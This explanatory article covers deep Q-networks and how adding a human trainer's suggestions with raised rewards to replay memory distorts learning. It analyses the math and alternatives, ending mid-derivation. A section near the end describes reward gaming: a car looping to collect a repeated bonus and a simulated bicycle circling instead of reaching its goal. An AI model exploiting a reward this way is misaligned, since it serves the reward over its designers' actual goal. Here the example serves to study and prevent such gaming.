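# Adding a human trainer's suggestions to the replay memory of a deep Q-network

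## How a deep Q-network learns from stored experience

A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, training on a stored memory of past steps. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Because the network trains on stored records, a person can change what it learns by adding records. Chen and Hickey (2018) tried this in *Parallelized Interactive Machine Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, with a network they called the Interactive Deep Q-Network. A human trainer watched a simulated car learn to drive and suggested better actions, and the software added each suggestion to the memory with a raised reward. The effect of these added records depends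 on how the ordinary network uses its memory.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Chen and Hickey's car drove in AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft. The state, which is what the agent observes at a given moment, was an 84 by 84 greyscale image from the front camera. The agent had three actions: forward, left and right. Its reward after each action depended on the car's distance from the middle of the street, its angle to the centreline and its speed. Leaving the street or hitting something brought a large penalty and ended the episode, which is one run from start to finish.

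A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A good policy must take later rewards into account as well as the next one, because a car that keeps going forward into a bend earns rewards briefly and then crashes. Reinforcement learning therefore evaluates a policy by the sum of all the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99.

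The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct Q-values needs nothing else in order to drive: it compares the numbers for forward, left and right and takes the action with the highest. The hard part is getting the numbers. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, gets them from a consistency condition: the value of an action has to equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Every step the agent takes therefore supplies a target,

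y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. If the episode has ended there is no future to add, and y = r. Training reduces the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so the network learns partly from its own guesses. The name for this is bootstrapping.

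Suppose the car has drifted to the left, and the current estimate of Q(s, right) is 2.5. The agent steers right and gets a reward of 1. In the next image the estimates are 3.0 for forward, 1.2 for left and 2.0 for right. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the error is 1.2 and the squared error is 1.44. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and a learning rate of 0.1 would move this entry a tenth of the way to the target, from 2.5 to 2.62. The entries for forward and left would not change, because the step gave no information about them. If the car had instead hit a parked van and received a reward of −1, the target would have been −1 and the entry would have dropped to 2.15.

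A table is useless for camera images, because the car almost never meets exactly the same image twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, and this was the first deep Q-network. It takes the last four frames together as input, so that it can pick up motion, and outputs a value for every action in a single pass. An update now changes the network's weights instead of a single table entry, so raising the value of steering right in one image also shifts the values in every image the network treats as similar. The car can therefore cope with a stretch of street it has never seen, but a bad update can also affect the values for many other images.

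### The replay memory and the parts around it

A network that trained on each frame as it arrived would learn badly, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the network's own actions determine which frames come next. If it mostly steers left, the car drifts left and the training images all come from that side of the street. If it then switches to steering right, the images shift to the other side. Mnih and colleagues warned that this feedback loop can leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge.

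A deep Q-network learns through experience replay, a method that Lin (1992) introduced and named in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The agent stores every step as a transition: the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and whether the episode ended. It then trains on small batches drawn at random from this replay memory. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar frames and mixes data from many past versions of the policy. The agent can also use each step more than once, which Lin valued because information about a reward passes back slowly through a long chain of actions.

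Chen and Hickey's memory held up to 500,000 transitions, and their network trained on a batch of 32 at every fourth step. If a full memory of that size drops its oldest transition whenever a new one arrives, each transition stays for 500,000 steps, or 125,000 batches, and is used eight times on average. Mnih and colleagues drew transitions uniformly and noted that this gives a rare, instructive transition no more chance of being drawn than a routine one. Prioritised replay, a later method, addresses this by drawing some transitions more often than others. But heavy reuse can mislead the agent. Lin describes an action that brings a large penalty 80% of the time. If the agent escapes the penalty once and then replays that step repeatedly, it learns that the action is harmless.

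Bootstrapping also needs a safeguard. If the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, every update that moves the prediction toward the target also moves the target. The usual safeguard is a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the values in y and stays frozen between occasional updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 steps as an example of the interval between updates; Chen and Hickey used 1,000.

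Some feedback remains despite these measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, described one loop that starts from any transition with a positive reward. If going forward earned a reward of 1 and the next image looks much like the last, raising the value of forward in the first image also raises it in the second. The maximum in the target then tends to be the value of forward again, so the target rises and the next update increases both values further. In the idealised case, where training replays that one transition indefinitely, the value climbs to r/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, regardless of the step's true value.

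An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never discover that another was better, so the agent picks a random action with probability ε (ε-greedy exploration). Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over a million frames. Chen and Hickey lowered it from 1 to 0.05 in only 5,000 steps, which leaves much less time to discover better actions by chance.

Reward clipping turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 during training. Mnih and colleagues introduced it so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. Clipping also removes the difference between large and small rewards of the same sign, which is a problem for any method that works by raising rewards.

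### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

The target y uses the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there or why it took action a. A transition in which the car steered right is therefore informative about steering right whether the choice came from the current policy, a random draw, an older version of the network or a person at a keyboard. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, lacks this property because its target replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent took next, so its estimates describe whichever policy produced the data.

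Replay memory relies on Q-learning being off-policy, since most of the stored transitions come from older versions of the network. The same property allows the network to learn from human data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists both demonstrations and replay buffers as sources Q-learning can use. However, the reward and next state in each transition must be what the environment actually returned for that action in that state.

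Lin cites Watkins's proof that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so a record full of bad actions does no harm. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of function approximation (a network in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad", because together they can make the estimates diverge. A deep Q-network has all three, yet such networks had learned many Atari games, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examined when the combination does damage.

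For anyone planning to add human data, the most useful measurement comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which trained pairs of networks of identical design. One network played the game, and the other learned from the same batches in the same order but never acted during training. The passive network generally failed to learn, even though the data was good enough for the active one. Across 57 Atari games, after 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than three quarters of states on average. In a harder test, the passive network began as an exact copy of a trained one, and its play still became much worse in all but the easiest games.

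Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to errors in the estimated values of actions that the data rarely contain. If the data hardly ever show the car steering left on a straight road, the network has to extrapolate a value for that action, and the value may be too high. An agent that drives for itself will then steer left, observe the result and correct the estimate, but a passive agent has no chance to do so. The gap shrank substantially when the passive network drew 10–20% of its training data from its own play, and it disappeared with an even mixture. A deep Q-network can therefore learn from a good deal of someone else's experience, provided that it also keeps acting and learning from its own mistakes.

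### Why exploration alone is slow

Chen and Hickey point out that a network that starts from raw images must learn which features of the picture matter and, at the same time, how to act on them. It learns how to act only from rewards it finds by chance. As a result, Lin wrote, learning takes arbitrarily long if the chance of reaching the goal by luck is arbitrarily small.

If the car needs ten left commands in a row to turn at an intersection, choosing randomly among three actions gives it a 1 in 59,049 chance on each attempt. Once the network has settled on going forward and ε has fallen to 5%, the chance is below two in a billion billion. The odds are better in real driving, since many slightly different sequences would get the car round the corner, but the same basic difficulty remains.

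ε-greedy exploration makes almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games with very rare rewards. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) did substantially better on both by starting training episodes from points that human players had reached. Newer algorithms need much less play than the first deep Q-network, which trained for 10 million frames, but they still score far below people on some games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of four methods averaged about 1,200 points on the game Alien after 100,000 steps, while random play scores 185 and the human reference is 7,128.

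### Four kinds of human input

People can help in several ways, and the ways differ in what they leave behind for the memory.

The least demanding way for a trainer to help is to score the agent's behaviour. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, call this evaluative feedback. It can be a number, a press of a right-or-wrong button, or a word such as "bravo", and the software can add the score to the environment's reward. Scoring is easy because the trainer does not need to know the right action, but this also means the score does not identify that action. If a car gets a low score for steering left, it still has to find out what would have been right.

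In a demonstration, the trainer drives the whole route and the software records every step. Lin was already doing this in 1992, storing each "taught lesson" with its real rewards and replaying it just as the agent replayed its own experience. The teacher did not have to be an expert, because the agent worked out the value of the teacher's actions from what followed them instead of copying them. Lin also recognized that copying could go wrong because people and robots sense different things, so the best action for a person may not be the best for a robot.

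In a takeover, the agent acts until the trainer takes control, and the trainer's actions are then executed until control returns to the agent. The resulting data cover situations where the agent gets into trouble, which a clean demonstration may never reach. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their takeovers tended to come after progress had stalled, and their corrections were of lower quality than full demonstrations. Takeovers still produce complete transitions, with a real reward and next state. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), stores these transitions both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

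A suggestion names an action but leaves the agent in control. Najar and Chetouani distinguish instructions, which come before the agent acts, from corrective feedback, which comes afterward and names what it should have done. In both cases the trainer has to know a good action, as in a demonstration, but only for one moment, and can suggest it with a single key press. However, a suggestion provides only a state and an action. If the trainer presses "left" while the car carries on forward, the simulator never computes what "left" would have led to, so the system's designer has to decide what reward and next state to store.

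## Writing a suggestion into the replay memory

Chen and Hickey complete a suggestion with data from the step the car has just taken. When the trainer presses a key, their software copies the latest camera image into the replay memory a second time, pairs it with the suggested action and assigns it a higher reward than the environment would have given. This takes only a few lines of code, but the new entry describes a step that never happened, and the network trains on it as if it were real.

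The suggestions were meant to save people some of the work of writing reward functions. A reward function for driving is tedious to design, and someone has to revise it whenever the car should learn something new. A trainer who wants the car to turn left at a certain junction can press the left arrow there instead of writing a formula.

### From key press to stored entry

A session starts with AirSim in car mode. The trainer launches a Python program and presses the space bar, and the car begins to drive, at first entirely at random. The up, left and right arrow keys suggest forward, left and right, and on-screen buttons do the same job. In outline, the program repeats this loop:

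```
at every step:
    image   <- front camera, 84 x 84, greyscale
    history <- the most recent images, including this one
    action  <- random with probability ε,
               otherwise the action with the highest Q-value for history
    carry out action; read reward and done from the simulator
    add [image, action, reward, done] to the replay memory

    after the first 200 steps, at every 4th step:
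        train on 32 entries drawn at random from the replay memory

    if the trainer has pressed a key:
        add [image, suggested action, raised reward, done] to the replay memory
```

Chen and Hickey keep suggestions out of the history, which the network uses only to choose actions. If the repeated image entered the history as well, the network would choose the car's next action from a sequence in which the street appeared to freeze for a moment.

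They describe the copied image as the "last trained frame". This is ambiguous because the network trains on 32 random entries at a time, and only at every fourth step. The phrase probably means the image that the program stored most recently, which comes slightly after the one that prompted the trainer to press. If the car makes ten decisions a second and the trainer takes half a second to react, the suggestion is attached to an image five places too late. This delay matters a lot at a junction but little on a straight road.

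The four fields of an injected transition do not record who chose the action, so the software cannot later find the trainer's entries to delete them, sample them more often or lower their rewards. Doing any of these requires an extra field or a separate memory for suggestions.

### The car and its settings

The car accelerates at a constant setting of 0.35, and its three actions differ only in steering: none for forward, −0.25 for left and 0.25 for right. A trainer who sees the car heading for a fence can therefore suggest a turn but cannot suggest braking. The reward is a sum of five terms:

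r(x) = Δd(x) + ∠c(x) + v(x) − e_oob − e_collided

In order, the terms stand for distance from the middle of the street, angle, speed, and the penalties for leaving the street and for colliding. Chen and Hickey give no weights or units. Since the formula adds the distance and angle terms, they are presumably scores that rise as the car moves closer to the middle and drives straighter. Adding raw distances would reward the car for drifting away from the middle.

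The network and its memory came from an example included with the AirSim simulator. According to AirSim's documentation, the example adapts DeepQNeuralNetwork.py, a program Microsoft wrote to play Atari games with CNTK, its deep-learning toolkit. Chen and Hickey kept the memory and batch sizes but shortened nearly every waiting time.

| Setting | Microsoft's Atari program | Chen and Hickey |
|---|---|---|
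| Replay memory | 500,000 transitions | 500,000 transitions |
| Batch | 32 | 32 |
| Training begins after | 200,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Training interval | every 4 steps | every 4 steps |
| Target network update | every 10,000 steps | every 1,000 steps |
| Exploration (ε) | 100% to 10% over 1,000,000 steps | 100% to 5% over 5,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Discount factor (γ) | 0.99 | not stated |

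Without these cuts, live training would be hard to arrange. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch the car for more than five hours before the original program began to train. Training now begins after 200 steps, which take 20 seconds. Random driving falls to its minimum in a little over eight minutes, and after that a suggestion may be the car's main chance of finding a better action.

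The network started from scratch. Chen and Hickey had trained a separate network to imitate human driving and planned to use it as the starting point, but they couldn't because the simulator was complex and time was short.

### What Chen and Hickey do not report

The most serious omission is the size of the raised reward. Chen and Hickey call it "elevated" but give neither a number nor a rule, such as adding a fixed bonus or always storing the highest possible reward. The reward function in AirSim's documentation gives some sense of scale. It adds a score for staying near the line to a score for speed. Each is at most 0.5 at the speeds the function allows for, so the car can earn at most 1 per step. It receives −3 once it is more than 3.5 metres from the line. At a speed of 20, a car exactly on the line earns about 0.03, and a car half a metre to the side gets about −0.74. A raised reward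 of 2 would exceed anything the car could earn under this function. But Chen and Hickey used a different function, so their rewards may have been on a different scale.

The two researchers do not report how many suggestions the trainer made, when the trainer made them, or whether holding a key down added one entry or many. They thought too many suggestions could do harm, since they planned to look for ways to stop a trainer from "over-training" the car. They also do not say how many people acted as trainer. The non-experts they mention supplied the recorded driving for the imitation network, which is a different part of the study. The results could therefore reflect the habits of one person, possibly one of the researchers.

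It is also unclear whether the raised rewards counted towards the episode totals that Chen and Hickey used to judge their method. Microsoft's program has a function that stores a transition and adds its reward to the episode's running record. If suggestions were stored with this function, they would have inflated the totals without any improvement in the driving. Writing them straight into the memory would have left the totals unchanged.

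Reward clipping might have cancelled the bonus. Chen and Hickey state that their network clips rewards to 1 or −1, but not whether this applied to suggestions. If it did, the bonus would have disappeared when an ordinary reward of 0.5 was raised to 2, because both would have become 1. If the bonus turned a negative reward positive, it would have survived and could have grown. For example, −0.5 and 0.5, which differ by 1, would have become −1 and 1, which differ by 2.

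Microsoft's program instead limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves a reward of 0.5 unchanged. It does this in the main loop, before it stores the transition, so a suggestion written straight into the memory would bypass the limit and keep its full bonus. AirSim's documentation shows no clipping. Its test for the end of an episode checks whether the reward is below −1, which could never happen if rewards were clipped first. The bonus may well have survived, then. Chen and Hickey's car did learn a left turn from suggestions, but this doesn't show that the bonus survived, because even an entry with an ordinary reward can raise the value of an action that the car has hardly tried.

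### How the program finds the next state

The target for any step that does not end an episode depends on the next state, which is not among the four fields in Chen and Hickey's entries. Microsoft's memory has the same four fields and finds the next state by position. It stores one image per slot, in order of arrival. When it draws a slot for training, it uses that image and the three before it as the state, and the four images ending one slot later as the next state.

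This avoids storing each image several times, and it works as long as every slot holds the image that followed the one before. An injected transition breaks the sequence. Suppose the car reaches a junction at image 100 and goes forward, and the trainer presses the left arrow. If the software adds the suggestion straight away, the memory looks like this:

| Slot | Image | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
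| 99 | 99 | forward | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | forward | 0.5 |
| 101 | 100 again | left | 2 (raised) |
| 102 | 101 | forward | 0.5 |

When the program draws slot 101, the state consists of images 98, 99, 100 and 100 again, and the next state ends with image 101. But the camera took image 101 after the car had gone forward, so the network trains on the result of going forward as if turning left had produced it.

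The insertion also gives the real transition beside it the wrong target. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the highest value the network gives to any action in the state ending in image 101 is 1. The target for left is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the target for forward should be 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. However, the next state for slot 100 now ends with the second copy of image 100, and the suggestion raises the value of left in that state. Once the network has learned that value, the target for forward becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.9 ≈ 3.1. In the stored sequence, the car goes forward, ends up where it was and then receives the trainer's reward for turning left. Forward, the action the trainer wanted to replace, therefore gets a higher target than left.

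Pressing several times at the same image increases the distortion. With three presses, the first copy's next state is the second copy, and the second's is the third. The raised rewards add up along this chain, so the target for the first copy reaches 6.1. The third copy's state consists of four identical images, as the camera would record from a parked car.

The network never trains on a suggestion for the image at which the car crashed, even though a trainer has the most reason to press a key in the moments before a crash. The suggestion goes into the slot directly after the end of the episode, and Microsoft's program never draws a slot if an episode ended in any of the four slots before it, because the images would then come from two different drives.

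Chen and Hickey do not say whether they changed the memory to avoid these effects. Anyone repeating the study would have to check for them again, because a later version of the simulator's documentation, *reinforcement learning*, describes training the car with Stable-Baselines3, a ready-made library, instead of the CNTK program. Keeping suggestions in a separate memory, with their own complete states, would easily prevent the damage to neighbouring transitions, but deciding what to store as the result of an action the car did not take is harder.

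### Four ways to supply the missing outcome

A designer can keep the image that followed the car's own action, treat the suggestion as the final step of an episode, predict the missing image with a model, or have the car carry out the suggestion. To compare them, suppose that turning left at the junction would really have brought a reward of 0.5 and a view of the side street, and that the best value in that state is 4. The correct target for left is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, against 1.4 for forward. If the memory stores next states separately, so that neighbouring entries do no harm, the four choices give these targets for left:

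| Choice | Reward stored | Value of the next state | Target for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the image that followed forward | 2 (raised) | 1 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 |
| Treat the step as final | 2 (raised) | none | 2 |
| Predict the image that left would give | 2 (raised) | 3.5 (estimated) | 2 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 5.15 |
| Carry out left | 0.5 (real) | 4 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 |

**Keeping the mismatched image** needs nothing that the software does not already have. The error is often small, because when the car makes many decisions a second, the view after briefly steering left is almost the same as the view after briefly going straight. But because both entries now share a next state, the target for left exceeds the target for forward by exactly the bonus, 1.5, whatever turning left would have led to. If the trainer had pressed the right arrow by mistake and a parked van stood on that side, the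 target for right would also have been 2.9. The comparison between the two actions depends entirely on the trainer unless the car later tries the suggested action and stores what happened.

The mismatch is worst when the car's own action ends the episode. If the suggestion is stored with the same "done" flag, it has no next state, although the suggested turn might have saved the car. Without the flag, its next state is the next image in the memory, which shows the car back at its starting position and has nothing to do with the junction.

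**Treating the step as final** removes the need to invent a next state. The target is just the reward, so the entry contains only the trainer's judgement that this action is good in this state. Karalus and Lindner (2021) tested something similar in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*. In TAMER, the agent learns to predict a trainer's scores, usually −1 or +1, and always takes the action with the highest predicted score. The method needs no next state because it assumes that the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account. Karalus and Lindner let the trainer follow a bad score with a correction of the form "in this state, that action would have been better", and the agent learned from the correction as a second example with a score of +1.

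Agents with these corrections learned faster than agents with scores alone on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. They still learned faster when some of the feedback was random. In another comparison, Karalus and Lindner gave the agent correct examples unrelated to its current situation, which helped less. This suggests the corrections did more than add data, although the comparison also left out a part of the training objective that pushed the two actions' internal representations apart. All the trainers were programs that had already learned the task, so the study does not show how people would give such corrections.

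The evidence applies only in part to a deep Q-network, because its values measure something different. In TAMER every value is a predicted score, and the maximum is +1. In a deep Q-network a value is a discounted total of future rewards. If the car earns 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99, ordinary driving has a value of 50. An injected transition with a reward of 2 and no future rewards counted would then set the suggested action's target at 2, far below the values of the other actions, and the car would become less likely to take the action the trainer suggested. To avoid this, the designer has to choose a raised reward on the scale of a whole drive's total, and the right figure changes as the agent improves.

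In Microsoft's program, marking a suggestion as the end of an episode would stop the network from training on the next four slots. If the suggestion went through the program's ordinary storing function, the mark would also wipe the history that the car uses for steering. A memory like the one in *Endpoint Replay* (2026) could avoid both problems. It stores a discount factor with every transition and sets it to 0 at the end of an episode, so that only the reward counts. A designer could do the same for a suggestion without marking the episode as over.

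**Predicting the next state with a model** comes closest to what the target should contain. If the model also predicts the reward, the designer does not need to raise the reward. In the example, the target would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.65, not far from the correct 4.1. However, a model learned from the car's own driving is least reliable for actions the car seldom takes, which are the actions a trainer has most reason to suggest. The network's value for the predicted state may also be inaccurate, because a car that has never been in the side street has no experience of it to learn from.

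The image that followed the car's own action can make the prediction easier. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that altering an observed sequence of events can be simpler than imagining a new one. Their models take what happened and predict how it would have differed under another action, given the same chance events. Where the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of the action, these models were easier to learn than ordinary ones and led to better policies. For example, if the car goes forward at a busy junction, the next image already shows where the other cars went, so the model only has to predict how the view would differ if the car had turned.

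*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reports a large gain from using the observed outcome in this way, in tests that included an underwater vehicle. A model that used the outcome chose a successful action in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for an ordinary predictor. A planner given the true dynamics but not the outcome reached only 14–23%, because it had no information about which disturbance had occurred. The gain depends on the disturbance also affecting the alternative action. A steady current or a lasting fault does so, but an unrelated disturbance at a later step does not. Neither of these studies added human suggestions to a replay memory, so they bear only indirectly on Chen and Hickey's method.

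If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer may be able to use the simulator itself instead of a learned model. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) ran a simulator forward from its current internal state under actions that the agent had not taken, and used the results as training targets. For a suggested left turn, this would give the true next image and reward. The method requires access to the simulator's internal state, so it cannot be used to learn from ordinary video or on a real road. The driving example in AirSim's documentation only resets the car to its starting position, so a designer would have to add a way to save the scene at the junction and return to it.

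**Carrying out the suggestion** avoids the problem. The car turns left, the environment returns a real reward and a real next image, and the program stores an ordinary transition. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, gave advice to a deep Q-network in this way on a pole-balancing task. Whenever advice arrived, the agent followed it and saved the situation and the advised action in a second memory. When no advice arrived, the agent searched that memory for similar situations and could follow the old advice again, with a probability that started at 80% and decreased over time. The trainer's input has a lasting effect without raised rewards because the agent keeps acting on it and each repetition produces real experience.

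Liang and Cruz found that their way of reusing advice sped up early learning on this task and on three others that used a different learning algorithm. As in the TAMER study, though, the adviser was a trained network. It gave advice at half of all steps and was right either always or 90% of the time, which most people could not keep up.

Recent work on real robots follows the same principle with human trainers. The system in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) plans short sequences of movements. When a person corrects the robot, the system stores the correction in the sequence, along with the resulting reward and state. HIL-SERL likewise stores what the robot did while a person was in control.

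Carrying out the action also lets the trainer teach a longer manoeuvre. If a turn takes ten left commands, each executed command brings the car to the next point in the turn, where the trainer can press again. With Chen and Hickey's method, the trainer can comment only on images that the car reaches by its own driving, so the car has to learn the beginning of the turn before anyone can teach it the middle. Karalus and Lindner describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent has to reach the situations an expert would reach in order to learn quickly, but it cannot reach them until it has learned.

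The drawback is that the trainer is now partly driving. A key press has to arrive in time to be useful, and a wrong one can put the car into the fence. In a simulator a crash does little harm, and it enters the memory with its real penalty, so the network can learn that the suggestion was bad. On a real road the same mistake could injure someone, so a designer might prefer not to execute the suggestion and to accept a less accurate entry.

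## What a raised reward does to the learned policy

When a trainer suggests an action that the car has already tried, the memory holds conflicting records of it, some with the environment's own reward and some with the raised one. The network has only one output for the action, so training settles on a compromise between them. The proportion of each kind of record determines how many suggestions it takes to change the car's behaviour and how long the change lasts.

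### The effective reward

Suppose the memory holds n ordinary transitions for turning left at the junction, each with reward r, and k injected ones with the raised reward h. For now, let them all lead to next states with the same fixed value V. Uniform sampling draws every entry equally often, so over many batches the network minimises

n(r + γV − Q)² + k(h + γV − Q)²

where Q is its value for left. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

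Q = (nr + kh)/(n + k) + γV

The fraction is the effective reward, the average reward the network receives for this action in this state. It also equals r + b × k/(n + k), where b = h − r is the bonus, so the value of left rises by the bonus times the share of left-turn entries that came from the trainer.

Suppose a car is at a junction where going forward is worth 2.0 and turning left is worth 1.4 (a reward of 0.5 plus 0.9 of discounted future value), so it goes forward. The replay memory already holds eight ordinary left turns when the trainer starts suggesting left, with a raised reward of 3.

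| Ordinary left turns | Suggestions | Effective reward | Value of left | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.40 | forward |
| 8 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.68 | forward |
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.90 | forward |
| 8 | 3 | 1.18 | 2.08 | left |
| 18 | 3 | 0.86 | 1.76 | forward |

The first two suggestions have no visible effect, but the third changes the choice from forward to left. Forward's value is 0.6 higher than left's and the bonus is 2.5, so the trainer's entries must make up more than 0.6/2.5, or 24%, of the left turns in memory to change the choice. The third suggestion raises their share from 2/10, or 20%, to 3/11, or about 27%.

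The change then reverses itself, because the car now turns left whenever it reaches the junction, and each turn adds an ordinary transition to the memory. Two more of these bring the value of left back below 2.0. The network's estimates lag behind the memory, so the car may make several more turns before it switches back. After ten turns, left is worth about 1.76, and the trainer would need three more suggestions to make the car choose left again.

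This dilution is useful because it lets real experience outweigh the trainer's suggestions, and it does little harm to a good suggestion. Suppose the side street is really worth 4, but the network values it at only 1 because the car has hardly driven there. The extra left turns prompted by the suggestions take the car into the side street, the estimate rises, and the target for an ordinary left turn climbs to 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. If the three injected entries keep their old target of 3.9, the average over all 21 entries is 4.07, so by then the suggestions have almost no influence on the value.

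If the car has never tried an action, n = 0 and the effective reward is h, the full raised reward. A single suggestion then gives left a value of 3.9, nearly twice that of forward. Further suggestions make the network reach this value sooner but do not increase it. A mistaken key press raises the value just as much. If left is really worth 1.4, the car must make four real left turns before the value of left falls back below 2.0. If the turn ends in a crash with a reward of −1, one is enough, because the average of 3.9 and −1 is 1.45.

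The averaging comes from the squared error, which Chen and Hickey used. Minimizing the absolute error would give the median instead, so three suggestions among eleven entries would change nothing. With camera images, n and k count all the entries that the network treats as alike, so the formula is only approximate.

### How the bonus reaches other states

In practice, the value of the next state also changes. When the best value at the junction rises, the target for the step that leads there rises too, then the target for the step before that, and so on back along the street. The increase shrinks by a factor of γ at each step.

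Only a rise in the state's best value affects the values of earlier states. After three suggestions in the first example, the best value at the junction is 2.08 instead of 2.0, so only the 0.08 increase is passed back. If the car had never turned left, one suggestion would raise the best value by 1.9. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1.71 to the value one step before the junction and 0.66 ten steps before it. With γ = 0.99, it adds 1.72 ten steps before and 0.70 a hundred steps before.

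The raised reward can help by drawing the car toward the place where the trainer wants it to turn. But trainers also press keys when the driving is going wrong. If the car drifts toward a fence and the trainer suggests steering right, the bonus raises the estimated value of being near the fence, and bootstrapping passes some of that value to the steering that took the car there. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn of the same effect with takeovers, where a single critic that learns from its own inflated estimates reinforces the actions that made the person step in.

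A car can then profit from drifting and recovering over and over. If it collects a bonus b every ten steps, the discounted total is

b + γ¹⁰b + γ²⁰b + … = b/(1 − γ¹⁰)

If a car collects a bonus now and again every 10 steps indefinitely, the discounted total is about 10.5 times the bonus with γ = 0.99 and about 1.5 times with γ = 0.9. At the higher discount factor, a bonus of 2.5 is therefore worth about 26. If reaching the end of the street gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode, the car gets a higher return by circling back for the bonus than by finishing.

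Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a bicycle that has to move along a line of positions to a goal. Every move has a reward of −1, and the last one, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. Moving one place forward and one place back now gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this forever and collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

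Injected transitions are less prone to this than a permanent change to the reward function, because the bonus exists only in the stored suggestions, not in the simulator, and every lap adds an ordinary transition that dilutes it. With three suggestions and eight ordinary turns, the effective bonus is 0.68 and the loop adds about 7. After a hundred ordinary turns, the loop adds less than 1. The risk remains if a trainer corrects the same drift on every lap. One key press per lap keeps suggestions at about half of the entries, so the loop continues to add about 13.

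The network also spreads the bonus to images that resemble the one the trainer reacted to. Teegavarapu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. Suppose a suggestion raises the value of left by 2.5 at the junction, and the network carries 30% of the increase over to images of a gated driveway. Left then gains 0.75 at the driveway, and if forward led by only 0.6 there, the car turns into the gate. The network can correct the error after the car tries the turn and the result is recorded, but until then the memory holds no evidence that the turn is bad.

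Backward and sideways spread can also reinforce each other, in the feedback loop that Chen, Wang and colleagues described for ordinary rewards. A raised reward strengthens this loop. If training replayed only an entry with a reward of 3, the value could rise to 30 with γ = 0.9, compared with the 3.9 that the formula gives for a fixed next state. Ordinary transitions limit this rise, but the replay memory may contain few of them for an action the car has seldom tried.

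### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide an agent without changing what it should do. Their solution starts with a potential Φ, a number that the designer attaches to each state, such as a score for how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

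F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a good state and loses it when it leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes this as subtracting the earlier addition in the next transition. For example, suppose the junction has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0, with γ = 0.9. A car that drives onto the junction receives 9. It loses 10 on the next step, which discounting reduces to 9, so the visit adds nothing overall.

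The same cancellation works over a whole drive. If it starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T after T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

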